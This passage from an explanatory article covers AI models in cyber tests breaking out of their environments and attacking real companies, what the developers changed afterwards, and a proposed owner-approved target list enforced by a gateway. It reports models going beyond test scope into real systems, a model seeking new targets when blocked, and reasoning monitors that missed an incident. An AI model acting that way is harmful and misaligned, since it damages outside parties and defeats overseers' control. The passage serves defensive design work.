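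According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not think its incidents needed public disclosure, because they had not harmed the companies. It also did not regard them as misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, because the model stopped once it realised the systems were real. In Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Google's Heather Adkins says the company made sure the three organisations knew. Anthropic's reruns suggest that a model that stops once may not stop the next time, so the fact that Gemini stopped is limited evidence that it would do so again.

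#### What the companies changed

Irregular disabled the exercise, expanded its manual review of what models do, and plans to recheck names before each run, because someone may register a fictional company's name after the exercise is built. Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process, and OpenAI promised to review how it approves outside tests. Meta promised a full account of what happened. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning the company's containment, its live monitoring, and how it decides to reduce safeguards for a test.

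Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detail. By default, its outside testers should now run cyber tests without internet access and verify that access is off before every test. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another. Every prompt should define what is in and out of scope with instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor given the scope should end any run that leaves it.

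Models also need a working way to stop a task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but the command didn't work. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to end the exercise, after the model's first target had gone down, the model used it within four turns every time.

### Lists of authorised targets

The cases of Microsoft's lawyers and Irregular's models both involved systems whose owners had not agreed to what happened. Permission depends on who owns a system and what the owner has allowed. A scan can show that a machine exists, what it runs and what name it uses, but not whether its owner has agreed to a test. Public registration records may help identify the owner, but they often name only a hosting firm or a privacy service. An agent can learn less about permission by inspecting its surroundings when its exercise is closer to a real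 network.

Someone has to establish permission before the agent starts, as in authorised penetration testing, and something other than the agent has to enforce it. The owner approves a list of addresses and accounts, with the permitted actions and an end date, and a person checks that the owner controls each entry. The agent's only route out of its environment is a gateway that blocks any connection to a destination not on the list. A blocked connection ends the run and alerts a person. The agent can't edit the list or the gateway's settings.

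Such a gateway works whether or not the agent treats an attack as authorized, so Opus 4.7's connections to the real company would have failed. The gateway also only has to check where an action is directed, not whether it is malicious, which is hard to determine in a log full of attacks.

Instructions alone are less reliable. AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, yet AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access without explaining how they could use it, which it considers a possible cause.

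A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A plain comparison of addresses avoids this failure because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

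For a company's own security agent, the list would contain the company's laptops, servers and accounts. If the agent tried to attack the outside address in the accounts example, the gateway would refuse the connection, even if an attacker had planted instructions in the records the agent was reading.

#### What a list can't settle

The list's accuracy depends on the person who checks it, and that person can miss things. Irregular checked its fictional name and still missed a real domain. Ownership also changes. If the company gives up a cloud server, the server's address may belong to a stranger a few months later. Entries therefore need an expiry date and a fresh check before each use.

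Entries can also be too broad. A list that includes a shared server's address covers every customer on that server, and one that included No-IP's 23 domains would have covered nearly 5 million names. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to be as specific as the permission. For a website on shared hosting, the hosting firm's consent may be needed as well as the site owner's.

A gateway also can't monitor what happens beyond a permitted destination. An agent allowed to use a public service can affect that service's other users. Mythos 5 entered a security company's systems with no prior information that the company existed. Anthropic's default of no internet access avoids this problem, but Irregular argues that some tests need the internet to be realistic, because real attackers use it. A capable model may also find a flaw in the gateway's software, so testers still need live monitoring.

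Even a perfect list of permitted systems limits only where an agent may act. An agent allowed to work on the company's file server can still disconnect it at the wrong moment, so the company also needs approval tiers for harmful actions.

Legal responsibility also stays with people. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the risk to organisations using agents was "no longer hypothetical". The US statute depends heavily on intent, and the developers say they didn't know their models could reach the internet, so prosecutors would probably struggle to bring a case against them. A company that knowingly let its agent attack outside addresses would not have that defence.

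The company cannot authorise action in advance against the outside machine that the accounts laptop contacted, because nobody there knows who owns it or can ask the owner for permission. The analyst can block the machine's address at her own firewall, save the records and send them to the hosting firm and the police, who have lawful ways to identify the owner.
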